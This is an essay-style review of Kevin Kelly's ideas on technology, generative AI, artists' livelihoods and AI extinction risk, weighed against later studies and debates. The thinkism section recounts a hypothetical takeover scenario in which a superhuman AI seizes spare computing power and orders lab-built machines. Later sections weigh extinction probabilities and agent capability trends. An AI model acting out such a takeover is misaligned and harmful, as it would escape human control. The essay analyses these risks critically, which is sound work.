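# Kevin Kelly on generative AI and the risk of human extinction, 2022 to 2026

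## Kelly's ideas about technology and intelligence before 2022

Kevin Kelly (born 1952) is an American editor and technology writer, best known as the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine. Since 2022 he has been one of the more optimistic public voices on generative AI, software that learns from large collections of human work and produces new text, images or other media on request. In that time he has also argued that AI could cause human extinction, but that the chance is too small to shape policy. Both positions develop ideas he published well before chatbots became popular.

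A large language model is a generative AI system that learns from text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of some equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. Much of the worry about existential risk from AI is that somebody will build a superintelligence before anybody knows how to align it.

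Kelly is an editor by trade and has no university degree. According to his *Biography*, he ran the *Whole Earth Review* from 1984 to 1990, a small journal that grew out of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools for people teaching themselves. He sat on the founding board of the WELL, an early online community, and was *Wired*'s executive editor until 1999. His books include *Out of Control* (1994), on machines and economies that behave like living things, *What Technology Wants* (2010) and *The Inevitable* (2016). In his introduction to *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*, an early 2023 interview on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith credited Kelly with a mixture of environmentalism and optimism about technology that shaped generations of founders and engineers. Kelly admits that his record as a forecaster is mixed. He told Smith that when he first tried virtual reality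 in 1989, he felt sure it would change the world within five years.

### The technium and protopia

Kelly uses the word "technium" for all human technologies taken as one interdependent system. It takes a saw to make a hammer and a hammer to make a saw, he told Noahpinion, and a modern factory needs computers to make either. Kelly also claims that the system as a whole has tendencies that none of its parts has and that do not come from human wishes. In *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life*, a talk for the website Edge, Kelly (2007) called the technium a superorganism and compared it to a child. He said humanity has to bring it up with good values because one day it will act largely on its own.

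He took much of this from Lewis Mumford, Langdon Winner and Ted Kaczynski (the Unabomber), who were hostile to what they described. Their writings persuaded him that technology forms a web with a direction of its own, and that the web is getting stronger. They concluded that people should dismantle it or at least shrink it. Kelly disagreed because he regards the technium as a faster continuation of biological evolution, and therefore as good for life on the whole.

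Kelly's best evidence is that inventions tend to appear in several places at once. By his count, 23 inventors made incandescent bulbs before Edison, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for a telephone patent on the same day in 1876. He also told Noahpinion that some 60 ancient technologies, including pottery and weaving, appeared in a similar order on continents that had little contact. He conceded that nobody can derive reliable laws with only one technium to study. Even if these examples are accurate, they suggest only that an invention comes within reach once its ingredients exist, so stopping one inventor rarely stops the invention. They do not show that the technium has leanings independent of people, because people everywhere want pots, light and a way to talk over long distances.

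Kelly uses the word "protopia" for the future he expects, one that gets slightly better each year while producing new problems. He coined it in 2011 in *Protopia*, a post on his blog The Technium, partly to answer critics who called him a utopian. He wrote that a protopia has as many new problems as new benefits, and that this makes it hard to picture and poor material for films. Kelly later estimated the improvement at one or two percent a year. At one percent, a quantity doubles in about 70 years and grows nearly twentyfold in 300.

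In *The Technium*, another Edge talk, Kelly (2014) explained how technology could bring improvement even if its problems keep pace with its benefits. He gave the example of a stone hammer, which somebody can use to build or to kill. Those two possibilities may cancel out, but nobody had the choice between them before the hammer existed, and Kelly counts the extra choice as a good in itself. In his view, that good makes the overall balance very slightly positive, and over centuries these slight gains add up to civilisation.

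Much of Kelly's argument depends on that step, which is not secure. It works well enough when one person is deciding what to do with a hammer. But when one person makes the choice and another suffers the harm, the new option does not benefit the victim, and the more destructive the tool, the less the extra choice makes up for the damage. Kelly also believes that the technium's power to change people is overtaking people's power to change it. A reviewer of *What Technology Wants* in American Scientist asked why, in that case, anyone should expect human choices to expand.

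### Steering by use

Kelly argued that technology is so interconnected that nobody can work out from first principles what a new piece of it will do. He developed the point in *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, on The Technium, as a reply to the precautionary principle, which holds that a technology should be proven safe before people adopt it. He used the car as his example. Early on, people worried that the engine might explode or the brakes might fail, and a careful test could check for both. The larger harms were exhaust from millions of vehicles, traffic deaths and long commutes, which appeared only once cars were common and so could not have been found in a trial with a few cars.

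Kelly's alternative, which he adapted from the philosopher Max More, is to try a technology at once and never stop testing it. He argued that people should forecast what they can, monitor constantly, compensate for harm quickly, and find a better use for a bad technology instead of banning it, because bans mostly shift a technology to another country or another niche. He also wanted known and proven threats to take precedence over hypothetical ones. This last rule matters for the later dispute about extinction, because human extinction would remain a hypothetical threat until it was too late to learn from it.

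In the 2023 interview with Noahpinion, Kelly described three levels at which people steer technology. Individual users steer it whenever they mute an account or choose one service over another. Each choice is invisible among billions, but he considered them together the fastest and most direct form of control. He credited viewers, with little help from regulators or media companies, for the shift to watching television on demand. Governments steer through regulation, which he called often necessary. Inventors and companies steer by fixing problems as they arise, and his example was the vibrating phone, which spared people the noise of ringtones.

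Kelly argued that regulation comes too early. The first report of a possible harm prompts calls for rules when nearly everyone still misunderstands the technology, so early rules "brake more than steer". He pointed to past panics over novels, cinema and comic books. His example of good regulation was the insecticide DDT. Farmers once sprayed it across whole plantations and poisoned the wildlife. Governments then redirected it to small, careful use in villages against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, where by Kelly's account it saved many millions of lives with little effect on ecosystems. The change took years, and the evidence for it was vivid.

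DDT is a good example of Kelly's method and the conditions it needs. The harm was visible while there was still time to act, it built up gradually, and the people who had made the mistake were around afterwards to correct it. Trial and error is a sound way to govern any technology that meets these conditions, but the DDT case does not establish whether AI meets them. Kelly expected AI to be harder to steer than social media because it touches people's sense of what humans are, about which they agree so little.

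### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on The Technium, Kelly gave a second reason for expecting people to have time. He disputed the singularity, a supposed moment when self-improving machines change the world so fast that nobody can foresee what comes next. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it by 2045. Kelly quoted a scenario from believers in which a new superhuman AI seizes the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how to design proteins a few hours after that. It then emails orders to laboratories, and two days later it has the parts for a machine that builds more machines. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

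Kelly argued that it is a mistake to confuse intelligence with work. He used the term "thinkism" for the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems, without experiment and action. His main example is cancer. Even if an AI read and perfectly understood every paper on cancer ever published, the papers would not contain a fact that nobody had measured, and reasoning about what the measurement might show is no substitute for making it. Somebody has to grow the cells, treat them and wait. The results will be messy and partly contradictory, so more experiments will be needed, followed by tests on animals and people. The experimenter's intelligence does not make these steps go faster, and directly observing whether a drug keeps a tumour away for five years takes five years.

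Kelly similarly argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He thought simulations could not replace such experiments, because a model runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. Somebody must therefore check the model against reality, and those checks can go only as fast as the real process.

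The thinkism argument is persuasive against the two-day scenario but much less so against a slower one, because it limits how fast an AI could make progress, not how much it could eventually achieve. Kelly agreed that a superhuman AI would accelerate science. An AI that compressed a century of medicine into fifteen years would upend the world without contradicting anything in his post. The argument also applies poorly to work that consists almost entirely of thinking, such as mathematics or much of programming. This weakness is particularly important for AI self-improvement. Kelly wrote in 2017 that inventing better minds also takes experiments and trial and error, which is surely right, but experiments on software don't have to wait for biological processes such as cell division.

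Kelly also expected more of AI in the 2008 post than in his later writing. He saw nothing in physics to prevent an AI as smart as a person, thought a smarter one probable, and allowed that it might arrive well before 2045. He later used the idea of thinkism to argue against the 2023 warnings of extinction, and then returned to the subject of the singularity. By then he had also come to doubt that "smarter than a person" meant anything.

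### The 2017 essay on superhuman AI

That doubt is central to an essay by Kelly usually titled *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* and reprinted as *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017). Long Now, a foundation for long-term thinking that Kelly helped to start, described the essay as widely shared. In it, Kelly compared believers in superintelligence to the Pacific islanders who prayed for wartime supply planes to return, and he attacked five assumptions behind the fear that AI will soon take over.

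1. *AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate.* Kelly replied that only the inputs, the resources people pour into AI, were growing exponentially, and that he could find no measure on which the results were.
2. *Engineers will build a general-purpose intelligence like the human one.* Human minds are not general-purpose, he answered, but a peculiar set of abilities that evolved for survival, and any design that does everything will do most things worse than a specialist.
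3. *Silicon can hold human intelligence.* Any computer can imitate any other given endless time and memory, but in the real world, he argued, only something close to living tissue will think much like a human at a useful speed.
4. *Intelligence can grow without limit.* Nothing else that physicists measure is infinite, and Kelly asked how anyone knows that the ceiling is not close to the human level, or at it.
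5. *A superintelligence could solve most of humanity's problems.* This is thinkism again, with the cancer and collider examples carried over from 2008.

The list rests on Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions and cannot be ranked on a single ladder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, had drawn it as a line running up from small animals to geniuses, and it is easy to imagine that line continuing. Kelly invited readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a squirrel, an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. He argued that nobody can, because each is good at different things. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do. A calculator is already far beyond people on one dimension. Kelly argued that future AIs will exceed people on many dimensions, but that no single machine will do everything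 better.

The squirrel example is good evidence that intelligence cannot be ranked on a single ladder, but it does little to show that AI would be safe. Humans cannot match a squirrel's memory for acorns, yet they decide whether its wood is cut down. They have that power because they are better at a few abilities that matter for control, such as planning, language and toolmaking. A machine with a large enough lead in those abilities could be dangerous even if it were worse than people at many other things. The computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed the essay in his book *Human Compatible*. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) shows that he called Kelly "remarkably perceptive" but placed him among the critics whose objections he found unconvincing.

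The other weak point is the first item on the list, because it relies on a lack of measurements and so holds only until somebody makes them. Kelly presented it, accurately, as a report on the evidence in 2017. The experts he asked told him they had no metric for intelligence. Kurzweil wrote back that each further level of ability takes exponentially more effort, so the levels arrive at a steady rate.

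Kelly wrote that he could be wrong, and that because people understand intelligence so poorly, the chance of some kind of singularity is "greater than zero". He agreed with OpenAI, then a young research laboratory, that engineers should try to give AIs values that match human ones, which is alignment, though he did not use the term. But he rejected letting the danger direct science and policy. He compared it to an asteroid strike, which justifies paying a few people to keep watch but should not determine how a city is planned.

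That comparison contains most of the position he would defend after 2022, but it depends on a probability he did not have. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from the record of past impacts. No such record exists for superhuman AI, and Kelly's "highly unlikely" was a judgement based on his five replies. If people know too little about intelligence to rule out a takeover, as Kelly argued, they also know too little to be confident that it is remote.

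Kelly also devoted much of the essay to his hopes for AI. He proposed thinking of AIs as artificial aliens, useful because they do not think as people do. Aircraft designers had started with flapping wings and ended up with fixed wings and propellers, a way of flying that no animal uses. Kelly expected that machines would likewise think in ways that no animal does. He guessed that people would solve some of the hardest problems in science and business by first inventing a new kind of mind and then working with it.

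## Image generators and chatbots as creative partners, from 2022

In 2017 Kelly had hoped that people would invent a new kind of mind and work with it. By 2022 he thought he was working with one. He spent six months with image generators, programs that make a picture from a written description, and reported on them for *Wired* in *What AI-Generated Art Really Means for Human Creativity*. Kelly's *Articles* page dates the essay to 17 November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

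### Pictures as co-creations

Kelly's main claim was that a good AI picture takes work. According to NAB Amplify, a trade magazine for broadcasters that summarised the essay, he described the process as a very long conversation. The user starts with a prompt that gives the subject and perhaps the lighting, point of view and mood. The user then picks one of the pictures the program returns, rewords the prompt, has the program redo part of the image or extend it past its edges, and may finish in Photoshop. Kelly wrote that a distinctive picture often involved 50 such steps and could take hours or even days. He therefore called the results co-creations. He compared a skilled prompter to a film director such as Hitchcock, who also made things by telling others what he wanted.

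He also reported that people were making more than 20 million images a day on Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, Artbreeder and DALL-E alone. Very few of those can have taken hours, since even half an hour each would add up to ten million hours of human attention a day. Most must have been quick attempts and discarded drafts. Kelly partly conceded this when he compared AI to the early camera, writing that anyone could push the button and get an image, but getting a great one was much harder. That is fair to artists, but a client who only wants a passable logo may not need a great image.

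Kelly expected most AI images to appear where there had been no picture before, in emails, text messages, blogs and newsletters whose writers could not draw or afford to hire someone who could. Such images, he wrote, "usually do not replace an image created by a human artist". Photography had not ended illustration either, and had greatly expanded the places where pictures appeared. He went on to predict in the essay that "not a single human artist will lose their job because of this new ...", a line quoted in temkblog's *The New Creativity* (2023), a teacher's mostly admiring response.

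The prediction does not follow merely from generated pictures "usually" filling blank spaces. Suppose each finished picture took 50 attempts, so 20 million images a day yielded 400,000 finished ones. If 99% of those filled blank spaces, the other 1% would still replace 4,000 human pictures a day, or about 1.5 million a year. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (2022) had warned of such replacement two months before Kelly's essay. It argued that some companies were already turning away from graphic designers for simple tasks, and cited the Chinese retailer Alibaba's automated advertisements. The teacher worried about a slower effect, which was how anybody would learn a complex skill once machines did the beginner's share of the work.

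### Interns and aliens

In the early 2023 interview with Noahpinion, Kelly called ChatGPT and the image generators "universal interns". Millions of people were giving them an intern's chores, such as writing a rough draft, summarising research or putting together a mood board. As with an intern, somebody had to check and improve the work, and Kelly thought that releasing it untouched was already embarrassing. He thought the programs produced average work by default because they had learned from everything people had made, most of it mediocre. He also thought that they could perceive and match patterns but not reason deductively.

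As in his 2017 essay, he expected many specialised, alien AIs. He now predicted thousands of kinds, each clever at some things and stupid at others, with humour that was "a little off". He thought some people would get ten or a hundred times more out of these partners than others. In a 2023 interview for the Dropbox blog, reposted as Lenovo's *How Kevin Kelly is using AI in his creative process*, he said the skill was something like talking to a dog, because users must learn which words work. He also quoted a programmer who said that AI could do 90% of his job and amplify the remaining 10%. Kelly found that exciting, but a worker who hands over 90% of a job can do several times as much work, so everybody stays employed only if demand for paid work grows to match.

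In April 2023 Kelly told the economist Tyler Cowen, on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, that he was making a piece of art with AI every day and posting it. The year before, he had made the daily pieces himself. Working with AI showed him a limit he had not expected. An image generator can in theory produce any picture, but the user has to describe it, and Kelly kept trying for pictures that he could not put into words. He told Dropbox that much of the greatest art is great because nobody could reduce it to a description.

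This is a real discovery about the tools, and it leaves some work for human artists. Not much of that work is commercial, because a client who commissions an illustration normally starts by describing it in a brief, which is already close to a prompt.

Kelly's largest project with ChatGPT was a kind of book that nobody else has read. According to Every's *Transcript* of a later podcast interview, he had noticed that Leonardo da Vinci, Martin Luther and Christopher Columbus were alive at the same time, and he asked ChatGPT to write their conversation while stuck in a hotel on a snowy evening. They got on so well that he asked what they might do together, and ChatGPT proposed a city in the New World founded on science and religious freedom. Kelly had it write encyclopedia articles about the city, start ten novels set there, resolve the contradictions between them and combine them into one saga.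 It also made covers and marketing copy. He had no plans to show the result to anyone, because making it had been more fun than reading it.

Kelly generalised from this in *An Audience of One*, a post on The Technium. He wrote that he typically spent 30 minutes to an hour on an image, that AI programs now made about 50 million images a day, and that hardly anyone but their makers ever saw them. He predicted that most art would soon be like this, closer to a diary or a walk in the mountains than to publishing. On the podcast he put the private share at 99.999%, which would leave 500 images a day for everyone else, so he can't have meant it as a measurement. If he is even roughly right, most AI images replace nothing, but illustrators still lose work when their clients use AI instead.

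### The prediction about artists' jobs

Kelly told Noahpinion in early 2023 that he knew of no one who had lost a job to an AI. He expected a few occupations, such as transcribing talks, to disappear, and the tasks in most others to change. He said worry about unemployment was mostly "third-person worry", in which people imagine somebody else getting fired.

Many illustrators live on commissions rather than salaries, so they can lose work without being fired. Kelly's prediction could therefore literally come true while artists' incomes fell. Researchers have much better evidence on commissions than on salaried jobs.

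Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short projects, from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared freelancers in design, image editing and art with freelancers in less affected occupations, before and after DALL-E 2 appeared in April 2022. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release. After it, the image workers had 2.1% fewer projects a month and 5.2% lower earnings than they would have had if those similar trends had continued. The average freelancer made about $200 a month on the site, so the loss was about $10 a month.

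That is a small effect, but it came early, and the gap was still growing when the data ended. Freelancers with strong records fared no better than the rest, and those who had earned the most may have fared worse. Hui and colleagues could not see work that people found elsewhere. They also saw only profiles that were still active in April 2023, so the results leave out any artist who had already given up and closed their account.

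Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, counted the projects that clients advertised on a leading freelance platform and found a much larger drop. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after the image generators appeared. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* gives the sample as 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023. The figures for the two drops can both be right, because some posts never lead to a hire, and when freelancers leave a platform, those who stay share the remaining work.

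*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found little sign of a fall in image work on online labour markets, and suggested that the generators were still too limited to affect many kinds of job. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of freelancers in Kenya, cites the contradiction between this result and the losses found elsewhere as a sign of how hard such effects are to measure. The two studies that found losses are more persuasive on this point, partly because the 2023 study tested image work only in an appendix. Its explanation also depended on the tools being weak in 2023, and they have improved a great deal since.

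A study of Pixiv, a large site for anime and manga artwork, bears more directly on Kelly's idea that AI fills blank spaces. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) tracked established artists who did not take up AI as a main tool. After a prominent image generator launched, the illustrators among them posted significantly less and viewers bookmarked their work less often. Those who drew characters that AI users also favoured, such as Pokémon, cut back the most, as one would expect if the AI pictures were driving them out. On Pixiv, then, AI images competed with human pictures for the same viewers instead of filling blank spaces, although a drop in uploads is not itself a loss of income.

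The evidence on salaried jobs is more favorable to Kelly. Christos Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, compared American arts occupations that were more and less exposed to AI, using payroll data from 2017 to 2024 and census surveys that include the self-employed. He found no general fall in artists' earnings. Some highly exposed occupations had weaker job growth in 2023, but the differences were modest, and total hours worked rose. However, he ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a large language model could help with, which put music directors among the most exposed and craft artists well down the list. The ranking was not designed to identify the people whom image generators threaten, so it could easily miss harm to them.

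Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) likewise reported "redistribution rather than replacement", because American job postings for creative professionals had risen over six months. Six months is a short period, and Adobe sells AI image tools.

Surveys of artists are much gloomier. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 visual artists, mostly American, between October 2025 and January 2026, after taking steps to confirm that they were professionals. 61% reported disruption to their employment or business, and 54% said AI had reduced their income. One art director and 3D artist wrote of the effect on their career, "They fired me". If that account is accurate, it refutes the prediction as Kelly worded it.

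The survey by Jiang and colleagues provides little evidence of how common such cases are. They recruited largely through social media, told people the survey was about effects on the workplace, and acknowledged that this probably attracted those with strong complaints. Of the respondents, 99% disliked generative AI. A survey by a Japanese freelancers' association found a far lower figure. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that about 12% of manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers had lost income to AI over the past year, including 2.7% who lost more than half. Some had lost contracts altogether when clients switched to AI.

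Lost work and falling income do not always go together. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) describes a survey by the Association of Photographers in the UK, which about 600 of its 3,000 members answered. Although 58% had lost work to AI, respondents' income had risen by 10% in a year. The share who had lost work was the same as in 2025, but PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* adds that the average reported loss had more than doubled.

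Kelly tends to treat partnership with AI as the alternative to being replaced by it, but many freelancers report both. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) covers 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of the 11 used generative AI, and six of those ten also said it was replacing human work. One graphic designer said AI took at most 15 minutes to make a logo that once took three to five days. AI makes each designer faster, but it also speeds up competitors and clients.

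Kelly's remark in early 2023 was probably an honest report of what he had seen. The Upwork figures suggest that commissions were already falling, but when they fall by only 2%, nobody can point to the day they lost their job. His forecast has held up fairly well for salaried artists as a group and badly for freelancers. He should have taken a warning from his own comparison with photography, which, as Makridis notes, reduced the demand for painted portraits even though painting survived.

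### Consent and copying

Some artists would object to image generators even if they had lost no income, because companies trained the programs on artists' work without asking. One painter in the survey by Jiang and colleagues tried Midjourney during testing and stopped using it after learning this. The Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, a call for evidence from artists in the UK, lists imitation of style and unauthorised use of work alongside reduced fees. The subtitle of *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) gives the main issues as consent, credit and compensation. PetaPixel reports that members of the Association of Photographers show 46% fewer photographs publicly on their websites than before, most likely because they fear that AI companies will collect them.

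Kelly thinks such resistance cannot succeed. He told Noahpinion that digital technology works by copying, and that even sending a message across the world means making many copies of it. He concluded that anybody who tries to stop copying, including of "art for AI training", is playing "a losing game", and that companies and laws that go along with copying will win.

He took this further in *Paying AIs to Read My Books*, a later post on The Technium. The AI company Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading a pirate library of some 500,000 books. Kelly found four of his own in it and felt honoured. By his account, the judge had ruled that training an AI on a book is fair use if the company obtained the copy fairly, so the penalty was for the pirated copies, not the training. Kelly argued that copies hardly matter, because an AI needs to read a book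 only once. He wrote that authors who want payment "have it backwards" and will soon pay AI companies to include their books, because a writer whose work is missing from the AIs will be unknown to everyone. He allowed that the law might need a new kind of right, perhaps a "Right of Reference".

The settlement poses a problem for Kelly's earlier argument. It did not stop the copying, but it made one way of copying very expensive, and a law can change how companies behave without making copying impossible. Even if copying is hard to prevent, the people affected may still be owed money.

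Kelly's advice also suits him better than it suits an illustrator. He wants his ideas to spread, and an AI can repeat them to millions of people. An illustrator sells pictures, and a program that can produce pictures in the same style competes for the same clients. Kelly wrote that the future danger for creators would be obscurity, not imitation, but an illustrator can suffer from both. In the Dropbox interview, he likened artists who refuse AI to writers of the 1980s who swore they would never use a word processor. The same difference weakens this comparison, because word processors did not learn from those writers' books and could not produce a new novel on request.

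### When making things is cheap

On 9 November 2026, in *New Units of Knowledge*, Kelly (2026) returned to the economic question behind his 2022 prediction, asking why anyone would need something another person made if everyone has a magic genie that makes whatever they ask for. He answered that a few giant AIs serving eight billion people will supply plenty of everything, but that most of it will be the same. "Difference becomes the valuable scarcity," he wrote. He argued that training a slightly different AI for each person would not be enough, because endless variety is cheap too, and people will pay only for a difference worth their attention.

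He also expected different AIs to need one another, because they would have different strengths and a large project might call for hundreds or even millions of them. Kelly imagined two excellent assistants, one devoted to its boss and the other equally devoted but also good at working with other AIs. The second would be more valuable because it could bring the others' abilities to its boss's problems.

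That led him to ask what people will share with each other. In the past they shared knowledge as books, then as software, web pages and apps. Kelly gave the example of someone whose AI has built a program to track their medical records and schedule their tests. If a friend wanted the program too, the prompts alone would not be much use, because the AI also drew on years of knowledge about its owner. Sharing the AI itself would give the friend an assistant fitted to someone else's life. Kelly concluded that people will share specifications, careful statements of what a thing should achieve, which each person's AI then carries out in its own way.

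This view is less comforting for artists than the one he held in 2022. If sameness becomes nearly free, so does competent conventional work, which is what many commercial artists sell. The evidence that distinctive work protects artists is mixed. A strong record did not help the freelancers on Upwork, though a designer can have excellent reviews for ordinary work. On Pixiv, Kim and colleagues found that comic artists suffered less than illustrators, since a comic needs a consistent style from one panel to the next. The illustrators most exposed to AI spread their work over a wider range of characters and avoided the tags that AI users favoured. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, one printmaker said AI art had brought in more customers for handmade things. A graphic designer was living on a single contract for work so specialised that it was hard to replace, and attributed this to luck.

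## His answer to the extinction warnings of 2023

In the spring of 2023, while Kelly was making an AI picture every day, others were warning that the technology might end humanity. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to make them stop if they would not. Business Insider reported 1,125 early signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000.

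Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on AI and its dangers since the early 2000s, did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he wrote that nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to prevent large training runs. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called on the world to make preventing extinction by AI "a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists.

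Kelly responded in June, in an interview with Warp News, a site devoted to optimistic news about technology. He paraphrased the statement as putting AI alongside pandemics and climate change, when it had named pandemics and nuclear war. This small mistake makes the statement easier to answer. Climate change is gradual and measurable, so it suits Kelly's method of watching for harm and correcting it. A full nuclear war has never happened, nobody has a reliable figure for its probability, and there might be no second chance. Governments still build treaties and military procedures around avoiding one. The signatories had therefore compared AI to a risk that shapes policy without any record of past cases, and Kelly thought the risk of extinction from AI should not shape policy that way.

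### What Kelly told Warp News

Kelly said the chance that AI would wipe out humanity was above zero, but close to the chance of an asteroid strike. As in his 2017 essay, he concluded that some people should work on the problem, but that policy should not be based on it.

He gave two reasons. One was that people overrate intelligence as a cause of events, so a machine could be far cleverer than anyone alive and still be unable to make much happen. The other was that the will to survive is stronger than the will to kill. Even an AI that set out to exterminate people would face billions trying to stay alive.

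Kelly held this view even though he considered AI "underhyped." He had told Noahpinion a few months earlier that it would change society more than electricity and fire had, but that the full effects would take centuries. In the same interview he said that governments should require "more than precautionary type of evidence" before using regulation to steer a technology. The pause letter's proposal put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that powerful systems were safe before building them. Much of the disagreement is about who has to prove what, and a very low probability of disaster would be a good reason to side with Kelly.

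He has not changed his mind since. In September 2026, Gilman quoted him in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* as saying that the choice people offer between heaven on earth and extinction "seems kind of silly to me".

### What the asteroid comparison depends on

Kelly never gives a number. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in a hundred million years, which makes the chance in any one century about 1 in 1,000,000. If that is the sort of figure he had in mind, the expected loss is small. To find it, multiply the probability by the 8 billion people alive:

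| Chance of extinction this century | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million |

The top row averages 80 deaths a year over the century, and assigning a few specialists to the problem seems about right. The bottom row averages 8 million a year, roughly as many as smoking kills, and nobody would tell a government to leave that out of its plans. So the comparison with asteroids depends on assuming that the risk is small and isn't evidence that it is.

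The table doesn't show how much any policy would reduce the risk, which matters as much as the size of the risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers did a similar calculation for a reduction in risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he estimated that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. A pause also has drawbacks, such as delaying medical discoveries, so even a 1 in 10 risk would not justify a shutdown that did nothing to reduce it.

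Astronomers can be relaxed about asteroids because telescopes have found nearly all of the biggest ones that come near the Earth, and none of those is on course to hit it in the next century. For AI there are only people's opinions, which vary widely. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. Hinton, who had said more than 50% in April 2024, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

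Harford, an economist, thinks trading such numbers is a poor way to start a serious conversation. Forecasters earn trust when somebody checks their predictions against what happened, and nobody can do that with human extinction. He describes one attempt to get around this, in which AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, which people can observe. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Those are upper limits, so they don't contradict Kelly's 1 in 1,000,000, but they are far too imprecise to support it.

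Harford's objection applies to low numbers as much as to high ones. Suppose somebody is 99% sure that Kelly is right and gives a 1% chance to the view that the risk is 1 in 10. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the asteroid figure. To keep it near 1 in 1,000,000, they could give the second view a chance of no more than about 1 in 100,000. Hardly anyone should be that sure about a new technology, least of all Kelly, who had written that people understand intelligence very poorly.

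This calculation has a well-known drawback: anybody could use it to demand attention by inventing a frightening number. It carries more weight when some of the people giving such numbers invented the technology, but they could still be wrong. Kelly's case therefore depends on his two reasons.

### Whether intelligence makes things happen

Kelly's claim that people overrate intelligence is true enough of human affairs. The cleverest people seldom run countries, and a brilliant plan achieves nothing if nobody carries it out. Here he applies his older argument against "thinkism" to extinction. An AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to make something, test it and spread it, all of which takes time in the physical world.

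The psychologist Steven Pinker made nearly the same argument in a public exchange with the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called most of the extinction scenarios "preposterous". He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting on it.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that nobody has a compelling reason to think progress will stop at the human level. He also pointed out that the models that translate best tend to write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, which counts against Kelly's 2017 claim that intelligence has too many dimensions to rank. Alexander also mentioned that an OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes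 problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that took no laboratory work to solve.

Learning a new fact about cells would still require an experiment. A bigger weakness in Kelly's argument is that many AI systems now work as agents and no longer only reason. An agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message, changes the program and tries again. This is the kind of experiment and action that Kelly said thinkism leaves out.

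METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how far agents can get with this. Its measure is the "time horizon", the time a human needs for software tasks that an AI completes with 50% probability (Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities AI needs for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. On METR's original chart, the length of task that the best models could complete had doubled every four months, an eightfold rise in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially.

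METR's time horizon trend looks real. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, and one plausible error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so some of the early progress was easier than it looked. Above 30 minutes, longer tasks get steadily harder.

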